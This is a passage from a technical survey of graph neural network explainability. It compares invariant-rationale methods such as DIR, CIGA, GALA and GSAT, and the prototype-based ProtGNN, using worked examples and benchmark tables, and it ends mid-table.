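
Here $\hat{G}_c$ is the rationale of one graph, $\tilde{G}_c$ is the rationale of another graph with the same label, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. In practice, a contrastive loss pulls the vectors of same-label rationales together and pushes those of rationales with different labels apart.

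The first version of CIGA needs the size of the causal part in advance, much as DIR needs $r$. The second version also rewards the complement for predicting the label, as long as it predicts no better than the rationale. Any part of the tree wrongly included in the rationale then helps prediction more in the complement, so training tends to move it there.

CIGA's guarantee requires that graphs with the same label vary no more in their causal part than in their spurious part, that is, $H(C \mid Y) \le H(S \mid Y)$, where $H$ is entropy. The 400 graphs break this condition because the conditional entropy is 0.81 bits for the motif and 0.61 bits for the base. Graphs with the same label then have the tree most in common, so CIGA selects it.

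### When the data cannot settle the question

Some datasets contain too little information for any method to identify the causal part of each graph. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the causal part mismatches the label in 20% of graphs in both environments, and the spurious part does so in 10% of graphs in one environment and 30% in the other. Someone who knew each graph's environment could easily see which part was stable. In the pooled data, however, both parts mismatch the label in 20% of graphs, and swapping their roles would give the same data. Any method that finds the causal part in one of these two situations must therefore fail in the other, however many graphs it has.

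Chen and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. "Variation sufficiency" requires that the link between any spurious part and the label differ between at least two training environments, while the link for the causal part stays the same. "Variation consistency" requires that the same part have the stronger link in every environment. Their formula for the second assumption requires only that the two strengths differ, which is already true in the example above, but their explanation makes clear that they mean the stricter condition. They argue that this condition often holds in chemistry, where the way people collect data is unlikely to change whether a functional group or a scaffold has the stronger link to the label.

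They prove that no method can work in general if either assumption fails. But even both assumptions together are not enough. Suppose one part matches the label in 80% of the pooled graphs and another part in 60%. The first part could be causal, while the second varies between 55% and 65% across environments, or the second could be causal, while the first varies between 70% and 90%. Both situations satisfy both assumptions and produce the same pooled data.

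Chen and colleagues' method, GALA, relies on a further condition to separate such cases. It first trains an ordinary GNN as an "assistant" that is likely to learn the spurious pattern. It then splits the training graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it misclassifies, and looks for rationales that same-label graphs share across the two groups. The theorem behind GALA assumes that the spurious parts of same-label graphs are unrelated across these groups and that the causal part has a known size.

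In the 400 graphs, the assistant would follow the base and be right on 340. Graphs labelled "house" sit on trees in the group it classifies correctly and on ladders in the group it misclassifies, so they no longer share a base across the groups. The motif matches the label in 75% of each group, so GALA can find it. If the assistant followed only the motif, the same procedure would find the base. Chen and colleagues argue that when the motif is more strongly linked to the label than the base is, the assistant learns both patterns, and in their tests the motif remained predictive in both groups. Whether this holds depends on what the GNN learns, which the pooled counts don't determine.

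### What close relatives swap

GREA, introduced in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), swaps embeddings between graphs. It estimates each node's probability of belonging to the rationale and uses these probabilities as weights to sum the node vectors into one vector for the rationale and another for the complement. It then adds the complement vector of another graph in the batch to the rationale vector and trains the classifier to predict the label of the graph that supplied the rationale. The node vectors already contain information from the whole graph, as in *GOOD*'s version of DIR.

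*Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAL, which also swaps embeddings. CAL weights both nodes and edges, and adds the complement vector of a randomly chosen graph to each rationale vector. It differs from DIR mainly in its loss. DIR trains a classifier to predict the label from the complement, whereas CAL trains the complement's prediction to give every class the same probability. The risk is that CAL can make a complement uninformative by moving a predictive tree into the rationale. With 90% of houses on trees in the paper's own training data, CAL raises a GCN's accuracy on unbiased test graphs from 86.0% to 93.3%.

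In DisC, Fan and colleagues assume that the spurious pattern is easier to learn than the causal one. They train one GNN with a loss that multiplies the usual gradient by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. With $q = 0.7$, a graph at $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its gradient and a graph at $p = 0.1$ keeps 20%, so training concentrates on the graphs this network already classifies well. They train a second GNN with more weight on the graphs that the first classifies poorly. After some epochs, DisC starts to swap the spurious vectors between graphs. DisC's edge scores depend only on the original features of the two end nodes, so if all nodes have the same features, as in BA-2motifs, every edge gets the same score.

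Chen and colleagues compared these methods on three-class two-piece graphs adapted from BA-2motifs. They left out DIR because they regard GREA as a more sophisticated variant of it. The column headings show how strongly each part is linked to the label, and the entries are accuracy in percent.

| Method | Motif 0.8, base 0.6 | Motif 0.7, base 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 77.3 | 42.7 |
| Extractor and classifier, no swaps | 83.8 | 38.3 |
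| GREA | 82.9 | 39.0 |
| CAL | 77.0 | 46.2 |
| DisC | 60.5 | 39.4 |
| CIGA | 84.0 | 43.6 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 72.5 |

GREA scores almost the same as an extractor and classifier without swaps. So its advantage when the motif has the stronger link comes from the architecture alone, and the swaps don't help when the base has the stronger link. CIGA fails in the second column, as expected from its assumption. GALA is the only method that does well in both columns.

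On real data, GALA averages 73.6 across eight datasets, compared with 65.8 for plain training and 62.4 for GREA. Most of its lead over plain training comes from one dataset of coloured digits, where GALA scores 68.9 and plain training scores 21.6. Without that dataset, the lead shrinks from 7.9 points to 2.2.

### How DIR scored when others ran it

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, compared DIR with their method, GSAT. GSAT learns the probability of keeping each edge and randomly drops edges accordingly during training. A penalty pulls every probability towards a default value, usually 0.7, while the prediction loss pushes it towards 1 for edges the classifier needs. These edges form the rationale, so GSAT doesn't need to fix the share of edges in the rationale, as DIR does with $r$.

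The table compares DIR with plain training in four sets of experiments. The entries are accuracy in percent, except for HIV, which uses ROC-AUC.

| Run by | Test | Plain training | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Spurious-Motif, $b=0.5$ | 39.9 | 45.5 |
| Miao and colleagues | Spurious-Motif, $b=0.9$ | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* | Spurious-Motif, $b=0.9$ | 49.6 | 41.9 |
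| Fan and colleagues | CMNIST-75sp, 80% bias | 50.4 | 10.0 |
| *GOOD* | Motif, new bases | 68.7 | 61.5 |
| *GOOD* | Motif, changed link between base and label | 81.4 | 72.1 |
| *GOOD* | HIV, changed link between size and label | 63.3 | 72.6 |

On Spurious-Motif with $b = 0.9$, DIR's score varies little, from 39.9% in the original paper to 37.6% and 41.9% here. The baseline changes much more, from 33.6% originally to 38.6% and 49.6%, so DIR's original lead came partly from a weak baseline. Miao and colleagues used GIN for both methods and tuned DIR extensively. They suspect that the different network explains DIR's lower scores, so they also ran GSAT with the network from the original DIR experiments, and it reached 53.1% at $b = 0.9$.

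The choice of network can matter more than the choice between these methods. PNA, a GNN that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours, scores 61.4% at $b = 0.9$ with plain training, and adding GSAT lowers this to 57.0%.

Miao and colleagues also used ROC-AUC, where 50 is chance, to measure how well each method ranks motif edges above background edges. DIR scores about 78 at $b = 0.5$ and $b = 0.7$. At $b = 0.9$, where the spurious link is strongest, its score falls to 49 and its rationales become uninformative, while GSAT still scores 72.

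The 10% on CMNIST-75sp is harder to interpret, because a model that followed only the colour would score about 10% on these test graphs, and so would a model that had learned nothing. Fan and colleagues blame DIR's fixed share of edges and its ordinary prediction loss, which they say doesn't capture how easily a GNN learns the bias.

The results on coloured digits in *GOOD* are easier to interpret because the benchmark also reports accuracy on test graphs that resemble the training graphs. When colour predicts the digit in training, DIR scores 86.8% on such graphs but 22.7% once the link between colour and digit changes. When colour is unrelated to the digit in training, DIR scores 31.1% even on graphs that resemble the training graphs, compared with 78.0% for plain training. DIR therefore learned to rely on colour and learned the digit shapes poorly, as one would expect from a wrong split.

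*GOOD* tests two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the test graphs have features not seen in training, but the labeling rule stays the same. In a concept shift, the link between an irrelevant feature and the label changes. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) lists the bases used in the covariate shift as wheels, trees and ladders in training, stars in validation and paths in the test set. In the size shift, the training graphs have 6 to 45 nodes and the test graphs have 68 to 155. DIR and plain training both score about 50% on these larger graphs.

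DIR beats plain training in three of the 20 graph-level tests in *GOOD*, all of them concept shifts in molecular data, and in those three it also beats every other method. *GOOD* attributes these wins to DIR's swaps, which weaken existing correlations. DIR's losses on all ten covariate shifts are unsurprising because the swaps create no new kinds of graph. But DIR also loses on Motif when only the link between base and label changes, which is the problem it was designed to solve.

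### What defenders of invariant rationales reply

One reply is that swapping works but DIR does it badly. Liu and colleagues reran DIR on molecules and polymers and found that it did poorly, with a ROC-AUC of 47 on the toxicity dataset Tox21. This rose to 74 when they added their own form of complement swapping to DIR. They attribute DIR's weakness to selecting edges separately, which they say loses the context of the atoms. In their own method, GREA, removing the swaps lowers the share of variance explained from 0.94 to 0.46 on a set of 595 polymers.

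These results show that swaps can improve accuracy when data are scarce. They are weaker evidence about spurious patterns, because Liu and colleagues split the polymers into training and test sets at random. Their comparison also lacks a plainly trained GCN or GIN.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity* that combining vectors doesn't produce enough variety. Their method, GRBE, swaps at the graph level, mixing complements from several graphs into new ones and attaching these to the rationales. They report average gains over earlier methods of 7.65% for the rationales and 6.11% for classification. More varied complements should help when the split is roughly right. If the split is reversed, though, GRBE would mix the houses, and the link between house and label would disappear, as it does with simpler swaps.

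Fan and colleagues found that swapping helps only once the two sets of vectors are well separated, and that otherwise the new examples may act as noise, so DisC delays its swaps. Other designs can easily copy the delay, but it protects against a reversed split only if something else, such as DisC's assumption about which pattern is easier to learn, has already led the extractor to the right part of the graph.

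### Does a better rationale generalize better?

All these methods assume that a model that relies on the right subgraph will do better on new kinds of data. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, test this more directly by giving the model the right subgraph. They train a GNN with a penalty on the gradients of all nodes outside a given explanation, which discourages it from using those nodes. Their Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage change in balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) on shifted data, relative to a GNN trained without the penalty.

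Zhang and colleagues used two synthetic datasets with known motifs and two molecular datasets annotated by experts. They divided each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one part and tested on the others. With the correct explanations and a GAT, the score is positive in all 32 tabulated cases, but half of the gains are below 3.5% and the largest is 10.6%. These figures somewhat overstate the typical gain, because they are the best results among the test parts for each training part. With GIN, the correct explanations lowered accuracy in two of the four cases on one molecular dataset.

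On the mutagenicity data, most explanations from eight post-hoc methods improved accuracy, but by much less than the correct explanations did. On the synthetic triangles, many scored exactly zero because the procedure reduced them to a path of three nodes. Such a path occurs almost everywhere, so no nodes were left to penalise.

A better rationale therefore tends to help when people supply it, but it may not when the model has to find it, as a comparison by Miao and colleagues shows. They trained GSAT with GIN both from scratch and from an already trained GIN. At $b = 0.9$, starting from the trained network raises the ROC-AUC of the rationale from 72 to 84 but lowers accuracy from 44.2% to 39.7%. The same happens at $b = 0.5$ and $b = 0.7$. One possible reason is that the test graphs have nearly four times as many edges as the training graphs. The extractor can rank the right edges first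 while the classifier still misclassifies a graph much larger than any it was trained on.

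## Classifying by similarity to learned prototypes

DIR and related methods explain a prediction by the part of the graph they keep, whereas *ProtGNN* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains it by comparison with typical cases. The network learns a few prototype vectors for each class and classifies a graph by how close the graph's vector is to each prototype, much as a chemist might judge a new molecule by its likeness to known ones. ProtGNN adapts ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). ProtoPNet compares patches of a photograph with prototypes such as the head of a particular bird species.

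### From a graph to a decision

An encoder, which can be a GCN, a GIN or a GAT, turns the whole graph into one vector $h$ by summing the node vectors or taking their maximum. The next layer holds $m$ prototypes per class, each as long as $h$, and scores the similarity between $h$ and every prototype $p_k$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(p_k, h) = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad d = \lVert p_k - h \rVert_2$$

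A linear layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the similarity scores, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. At the start of training, each prototype has weight 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class.

The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when the graph coincides with a prototype. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the score is 9.21 at $d^2 = 0$, 2.40 at $d^2 = 0.1$ and 0.69 at $d^2 = 1$. The score approaches zero as the distance grows but never reaches it.

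Suppose a network has two prototypes for "house" and two for "cycle", and the last layer still has its initial weights. A graph arrives with these distances:

| Prototype | $d^2$ | Score | Adds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| House A | 0.1 | 2.40 | house |
| House B | 1 | 0.69 | house |
| Cycle A | 1 | 0.69 | cycle |
| Cycle B | 1 | 0.69 | cycle |

The logits are 3.09 for "house" and 1.39 for "cycle", which gives "house" a probability of 85%. Without House A, the logit for "house" would be only 0.69, and the prediction would be "cycle". If the graph matched House A exactly, the probability of "house" would rise to 99.98%. An exact match counts as much as thirteen prototypes at $d^2 = 1$, so one or two prototypes can easily determine a prediction.

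ProtoPNet compares each prototype with every patch of the image and keeps the best match, whereas ProtGNN compares it with the vector of the entire graph. Training later ties each prototype to a small subgraph, so ProtGNN ends up comparing a small subgraph with a whole graph. In the house-and-tree graph, one round of plain summing followed by sum pooling gives 47 for the whole graph and 17 for the house alone. The squared distance is 900 and the score is about 0.001, even though the graph contains the house. If no tree node has more than three neighbours, maximum pooling gives 4 in both cases and the match is exact. A trained encoder can shrink the gap, but with sum pooling the comparison still depends on the size of the graph.

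### The losses that place the prototypes

The training loss adds three terms to the usual cross-entropy, which penalises wrong or unsure predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sep} + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{Div}$$

$$\mathrm{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}} \lVert f(x_i) - p_j \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathrm{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}} \lVert f(x_i) - p_j \rVert_2^2$$

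$$\mathrm{Div} = \sum_{k}\ \sum_{\substack{i \neq j \\ p_i, p_j \in P_k}} \max\big(0,\ \cos(p_i, p_j) - s_{\max}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $x_i$ is a training graph with label $y_i$, and $P_k$ is the set of prototypes of class $k$. The cluster loss pulls each graph towards the nearest prototype of its own class, and the separation loss pushes it away from the nearest prototype of any other class. The diversity loss penalises prototypes of one class that point in similar directions. Zhang and colleagues added the diversity loss to the ProtoPNet losses after they found that some prototypes nearly coincided.

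They set the three weights to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. In the example above, the graph contributes 0.167 through the cross-entropy, 0.01 through the cluster loss and −0.05 through the separation loss. If the cosine similarity between the two house prototypes is 0.8, it exceeds the default threshold of 0.3 by 0.5. The diversity loss counts this excess twice, once for each order of the pair, so it adds 0.01 after weighting.

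Each of these terms has a weakness that a builder should know about:

- The cluster loss involves only the nearest prototype of the right class. The others can lie far from every training graph, where they contribute little to any score but still take up space in the explanation.
- The separation loss has no lower limit. If the squared distance to the nearest foreign prototype is on average more than twice the distance to the nearest own one, stretching all vectors lowers the sum of the weighted cluster and separation losses. ProtoPNet avoids this by passing its features through a sigmoid, which keeps them between 0 and 1.
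- The diversity loss measures angles, while the similarity score measures distances. Two short vectors at a right angle can be very close together and still escape the penalty.

### Projection by tree search

Nobody can draw a prototype vector directly. Projection therefore replaces it with the vector of the nearest subgraph from a training graph of the same class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{\tilde h \in H_j} \lVert \tilde h - p_j \rVert_2$$

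The set $H_j$ contains the vectors of all such subgraphs, and there are far too many to check. A molecule of 24 atoms has almost 17 million subsets of its atoms, although only the connected ones qualify.

ProtGNN looks for a subgraph similar to the prototype with Monte Carlo tree search, which makes a limited number of trials and concentrates them on branches that have scored well. ProtGNN follows the same procedure as SubgraphX, a post-hoc explainer from *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), but rates subgraphs by their similarity to the prototype rather than by their estimated contribution to the prediction.

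The search starts from a full training graph and removes one node at a time. For every possible removal $a$ from a given subgraph, it records the number of visits $C$, the average final score $Q$ of those visits, and the similarity $R$ of the subgraph that the removal leaves. With the default settings, it runs as follows:

1. From the current subgraph, list up to ten removals that keep it connected, favouring nodes at the edge with the fewest neighbours. Encode each resulting subgraph to get $R$.
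2. Make the removal with the highest value of $Q + \lambda R\,\dfrac{\sqrt{\sum_b C_b}}{1 + C}$, where the sum runs over all removals from this subgraph and $\lambda = 5$.
3. Repeat until at most five nodes remain.
4. Compute the similarity of this last subgraph to the prototype, and update $C$ and $Q$ for every removal on the path.
5. Return to the full graph. After 20 such rounds, choose the subgraph with the highest similarity among all that the search has expanded.

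Suppose the search has made removal A three times, with $Q = 2.4$ and $R = 2.4$, and removal B once, with $Q = 1.8$ and $R = 2.0$. The formula gives 8.4 for A and 11.8 for B, so the next round tries B even though its average, $Q$, is lower. After many visits the second term shrinks and the choice depends on the averages. In the first round all counts are zero, so every removal ties and the path depends on how the code breaks ties.

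The search's preference for removing nodes with few neighbours can affect how a prototype is drawn. In the house-and-tree graph, every house node has at least two neighbours, and the tree always has a tip with one. If the search removes only nodes with the fewest neighbours, every path removes the tree and ends at the house, whatever the prototype encodes. A drawing of a house would then be weak evidence of what the prototype encodes. Running the same search with a random vector in place of the prototype would show how much of a drawing comes from the removal rule.

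On molecules, the same rule makes the search less likely to keep small groups at the edge. Each oxygen atom in an NO₂ group has a single neighbour, so the search tends to remove it before any atom in a ring. In *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, Seo, Kim and Park show ProtGNN prototypes with many carbon rings and no NO₂. They attribute this to the comparison with the whole graph, but the removal rule may contribute. Zhang and colleagues' own drawings include NO₂ groups, so the rule doesn't always remove them.

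### Selecting a subgraph for each prototype

ProtGNN's scores don't show which part of the input resembles a prototype. ProtGNN+ adds a small network, the conditional subgraph sampler, which selects a separate subgraph of the input for each prototype. It gives the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ the weight

$$e_{ij} = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}_\theta([z_i; z_j; p_k])\big)$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the node vectors from the encoder, the square brackets join the three vectors end to end, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\theta$ is a multi-layer network with parameters $\theta$. The encoder then processes the weighted graph $G_s$, and its output replaces $h$ in the similarity score. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximise

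$$\mathrm{sim}(p_k, f(G_s)) - \lambda_b \max\Big(0,\ \sum e_{ij} - B\Big)$$

The default budget $B = 10$ and penalty weight $\lambda_b = 0.01$ set a loose limit. The budget applies to the sum of the edge weights, so all sixteen edges of the house-and-tree graph can stay at 0.6 without any penalty. Keeping all sixteen at full weight adds a penalty of only 0.06, while moving from $d^2 = 1$ to $d^2 = 0.1$ gains 1.70. The sum also depends on how the code stores edges. If it stores each edge in both directions, a budget of 10 covers five edges, one fewer than the house has. It is therefore worth checking how many edges the sampler keeps.

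The sampler runs for the prototypes of every class, so in a house graph it also searches for the part most like a cycle. This can raise the wrong class's score as well as the right one's. The tree can also influence which edges the sampler selects, as it can with DIR's extractor.

For node classification, the search and the sampler both work within the neighbourhood that can affect the node's vector.

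### Schedule and default settings

Zhang and colleagues published code that builds on the DIG library and keeps its settings in one configuration file. Their paper gives these values:

| Part | Default settings |
|---|---|
| Prototypes | $m = 5$ per class, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ |
| Loss weights | cluster 0.10, separation 0.05, diversity 0.01 |
| Diversity threshold | cosine of 0.3 |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.005 |
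| Training length | up to 500 epochs, with early stopping on validation accuracy |
| Projection | every 50 epochs after epoch 100 |
| Tree search | 20 rounds, up to 10 removals per subgraph, stop at 5 nodes |
| Sampler | three layers, trained after epoch 200, $B = 10$, $\lambda_b = 0.01$ |

With these values, the first projection happens at epoch 150. Once the encoder and the prototypes have settled, ProtGNN+ alternates between training the sampler and training the rest of the network. It still uses tree search for projection, which Zhang and colleagues found more stable.

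In ProtGNN, training continues to change the encoder and the prototypes after each projection, so a prototype soon stops matching its drawing, which shows the subgraph that replaced it. If early stopping selects epoch 340, for example, the last projection took place 40 epochs earlier. Chen and colleagues avoid this mismatch in ProtoPNet by freezing the encoder and prototypes after projection and training only the last layer. Developers can do the same in ProtGNN by ending with a projection, freezing the encoder and prototypes, and then measuring accuracy.

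### When pruning leaves the prediction unchanged

ProtGNN+ scores pruned graphs, so it might misclassify a graph that ProtGNN classifies correctly. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives conditions that rule this out. Let $p_l^k$ be prototype $l$ of class $k$, and let $h_l^k$ be the vector of the subgraph selected for it. The theorem assumes that both versions share one encoder, that every class has $m$ prototypes, and that the last layer has weights of exactly 1 and 0. It also requires a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for which the following hold:

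- For every prototype of the correct class, $\lVert h - h_l^k \rVert \le (\sqrt{1+\delta} - 1)\lVert h - p_l^k \rVert$ and $\lVert h - p_l^k \rVert \le \sqrt{1-\delta}$.
- For every prototype of another class, $\lVert h - h_l^k \rVert \le \theta \lVert h - p_l^k \rVert - \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\theta = \min\big(\sqrt{1+\delta} - 1,\ 1 - 1/\sqrt{2-\delta}\big)$.

If ProtGNN classifies the graph correctly and its two highest logits are at least $2m\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$ apart, then ProtGNN+ classifies it correctly too.

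The margin follows from bounding how much pruning can change a single score. For a prototype of the correct class, the conditions imply that $d^2$ grows by a factor of at most $1+\delta$ and that the original $d^2$ is at most $1-\delta$. The score can then fall by at most $\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$. Under the condition for the other classes, each of their scores can rise by at most the same amount. With $m$ prototypes per class, the correct logit can fall by at most $m$ times this amount and a wrong one can rise by as much, which gives the factor $2m$.

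For $m = 5$, the required margin is about 6.9 when $\delta$ is close to 0 or 1 and peaks at 8.1 when $\delta = 0.5$. In a two-class task, a gap of 6.9 means a probability of 99.9%, so the theorem covers only predictions that are nearly certain. The worked example has two prototypes per class and a gap of 1.70, which is below the required 2.8 to 3.2.

The conditions on distance are also demanding. All five prototypes of the correct class must lie within a distance of 1 from the graph, although the cluster loss pulls only the nearest one closer and the diversity loss spreads them out. Pruning must leave the vector almost unchanged. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $d^2 = 0.1$, it can move the vector by at most 0.07, and with an exact match it cannot move the vector at all. A sampler that discards most of a large graph will rarely stay within these limits.

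The assumption about the weights holds only at the start of training, because training updates the last layer. Suppose training changes the weight of Cycle A for "house" from 0 to −0.5. A rise in that prototype's score then raises the logit for "cycle" and lowers the one for "house", and the total change can exceed the bound. ProtoPNet has a theorem with the same bound and assumption, but it covers projection instead of pruning. The assumption is more reasonable there because Chen and colleagues add a final training stage that pushes each prototype's weights for other classes towards zero.

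Zhang and colleagues take the similar accuracy of ProtGNN and ProtGNN+ as empirical support for the theorem. But the two models could have similar average accuracy even if no graph met the theorem's conditions. Counting the test graphs that meet them would be a direct check.

### Accuracy against the unmodified networks

Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with the plain encoders on MUTAG, Graph-SST2 and three other datasets. BBBP contains molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. Graph-Twitter, like Graph-SST2, contains sentences labelled by sentiment. In BA-Shape, the network classifies each node as belonging to the random base or to a certain position in an attached house. Each cell gives the percent accuracy of the plain network, ProtGNN and ProtGNN+, in that order.

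| Dataset | GCN | GIN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 73.3 / 76.7 / 73.3 | 93.3 / 90.7 / 91.7 | 75.0 / 78.3 / 81.7 |
| BBBP | 84.6 / 89.4 / 88.0 | 86.2 / 86.5 / 85.9 | 83.0 / 85.9 / 85.5 |
| Graph-SST2 | 89.7 / 89.9 / 89.0 | 92.2 / 92.0 / 92.3 | 88.1 / 89.1 / 88.7 |
| Graph-Twitter | 67.5 / 68.9 / 66.1 | 66.2 / 75.2 / 76.5 | 69.6 / 64.8 / 66.4 |
| BA-Shape | 91.9 / 95.7 / 94.3 | 92.9 / 95.2 / 95.5 | 92.9 / 93.4 / 93.2 |

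ProtGNN beats the plain network in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and ProtGNN+ does so in nine, with one tie. The prototype layer therefore doesn't seem to lower accuracy much on average, but most of the individual differences are too small to interpret, given that each figure is the mean of only three random splits. For example, GCN improves from 84.6% to 89.4% on BBBP, with standard deviations of 3.4 and 4.1 points, and GAT drops from 69.6% to 64.8% on Graph-Twitter, with standard deviations of 6.5 and 4.0. The clearest effect is GIN's gain of 9.0 points on Graph-Twitter, where the standard deviations are 1.3 and 2.8.

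MUTAG is too small for comparisons this fine. A test set holds about 19 molecules, so each molecule accounts for about 5 percentage points of accuracy, and GIN's drop from 93.3% to 90.7% amounts to half a molecule per test set. Seo and colleagues ran ten splits with GIN as the encoder and measured 80.5% for both the plain network and ProtGNN, with standard deviations of 7.9 and 9.1 points. Zhang and colleagues also found little difference between the two, but their accuracies were both more than ten points higher.

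Evaluation on random splits also doesn't show how ProtGNN handles spurious patterns. If 90% of house motifs are attached to trees in both the training and the test data, a "house" prototype that encodes a tree will score well on both. None of the three added losses discourages such a prototype.

### Training time

On BBBP, with a GCN encoder and one Tesla V100 graphics card, training took 178 seconds for the plain GCN, 506 for ProtGNN and 633 for ProtGNN+. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ProtGNN+'s sampler with tree search throughout training, it took more than two hours, at least eleven times as long. They attribute most of the extra time over a GCN to the tree search in projection.

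ProtGNN's running time is short enough to raise doubts about how thorough the projection was. BBBP has 2,039 molecules, about 1,630 of them in the training set. Each training molecule is searched once for each of the five prototypes of its class, so a projection takes about 8,150 searches, and a full run of 500 epochs has eight projections. ProtGNN took 328 seconds longer than the GCN, which leaves about 5 milliseconds per search. Reducing a molecule of 24 atoms to five takes 19 removals, and the search encodes up to ten subgraphs before each removal, so the first of its 20 rounds can involve 190 subgraphs. The runs may have stopped early, or the projection may have searched only a sample of the training graphs. If it searched a sample, a projected prototype is the best match in that sample but not necessarily in the whole training set.

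Once trained, ProtGNN classifies a graph by running the encoder once and computing the distance to each prototype, without any search. ProtGNN+ also encodes one subgraph per prototype, or ten in a two-class task with the default settings. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) extract subgraphs with random walks instead of tree search, and report training speed-ups of up to 12.8 times.

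### What "always faithful" covers

Zhang and colleagues write that ProtGNN's explanations take part in the computation and are "always faithful to the classification decisions". This is true of the similarity scores because they are the last layer's only input, so the scores and their weights account for every logit exactly. In the worked example, 2.40 and 0.69 add up to the logit for "house", and anyone can calculate the prediction without House A.

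A score of 2.40 for a vector means little to a chemist, who needs to see what the vector stands for. Drawing the vector as a subgraph implies things that the architecture doesn't guarantee. Even right after projection, when the prototype equals the vector of the drawn subgraph, other graphs can have the same vector. With one round of plain summing and sum pooling, a house and a pair of triangles that share a corner both give 17, because each has five nodes and six edges. A better encoder would separate these two, but a drawing would still show only one of the graphs that lie close to the prototype.

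A drawing also doesn't show which of its features matter. Zhang and colleagues note that their prototypes for mutagenic molecules contain NO₂ groups and carbon rings, which they consider typical of mutagens. But every molecule in MUTAG contains NO₂, so the vector must encode something more, such as the number of these groups or their position on the rings, and the drawing doesn't identify it.

Plain ProtGNN does not identify which part of the input matches a prototype, so any subgraph highlighted in the input comes from a separate procedure run after the prediction. ProtGNN+ does better because it computes its scores from the sampled subgraph. But the network uses edge weights between 0 and 1, while a drawing shows each edge as either present or absent. An edge with a weight of 0.4 may be missing from the drawing and still have affected the score.

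The published evidence for these drawings consists mainly of examples. Zhang and colleagues show that ProtGNN+ marks the NO₂ group in one molecule and the house for one node of BA-Shape, while GNNExplainer and PGExplainer miss parts of them. These examples support the claim that the explanations are plausible but don't test whether they are faithful. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) argue in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* that explanations in terms of prototypes are faithful by construction, but that converting them into subgraphs is usually inexact and loses this guarantee. Later tests also cast doubt on the prototypes themselves. Liu and colleagues report that masking highly weighted prototypes changes predictions little, and Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) report in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* that altering prototypes often barely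 affects which part of the input an explainer marks.

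## Making prototypes readable

ProtGNN scores similarity by the distance between two vectors, but a reader judges it by comparing two drawings, and these two methods can give completely different results. For example, two hexagons that share an edge (the carbon skeleton of decalin) look different from two pentagons joined by an edge (the carbon skeleton of bicyclopentyl), but both graphs have ten nodes and eleven edges. In both, two adjacent nodes have three neighbours each, four nodes are next to one of these two, and the last four are one step further away and form two linked pairs.

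If all nodes start with the same features, nodes in matching positions collect the same information in every round of message passing. Any message-passing network therefore gives the two graphs the same vector, whatever its depth or learned weights. If one graph is the prototype and the other is the input, ProtGNN's similarity score reaches its maximum of 9.21, although a chemist would see rings of different sizes. Adding ring size as a node feature separates this pair, but the designer has to know in advance that ring size matters.

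Graphs with different vectors can also end up misleadingly close, because ProtGNN's cluster loss pulls graphs towards prototypes with the same label, whether or not they look alike.

### Evidence from image networks

Researchers have studied this gap more closely in image networks such as ProtoPNet, from which ProtGNN takes its similarity score. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) showed that ProtoPNet handles adversarial examples and compression artefacts poorly, according to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025). Such changes can alter which prototypes match even when a person hardly notices them.

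Schlinge and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and two later designs, ProtoPool and PIPNet, on photographs of birds, other animals and cars. In ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, the image vectors were so close together that they were hard to tell apart. The researchers conclude that these networks mainly encode general shape and colour rather than distinct parts such as a beak. PIPNet separated the parts much better and was the most stable when the researchers slightly changed the images' brightness, colour and sharpness. PIPNet's training rewards it for assigning two altered views of the same image patch to the same prototype.

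Schlinge and colleagues also counted the prototypes that scored more than a tenth of the highest score. For an average bird photograph, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes did, compared with 68 in PIPNet. An explanation that shows the top five therefore leaves out most of the prototypes that contributed to ProtoPNet's prediction. The study changed the original training recipes, so better training might narrow these differences. The results don't carry over directly to graphs, but ProtGNN has no counterpart to PIPNet's paired views.

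Several graph designs try to make prototypes easier to read. Some use a coarsened graph, in which each node stands for a group of nodes in the original graph.

| Design | What the user sees | What the prediction uses |
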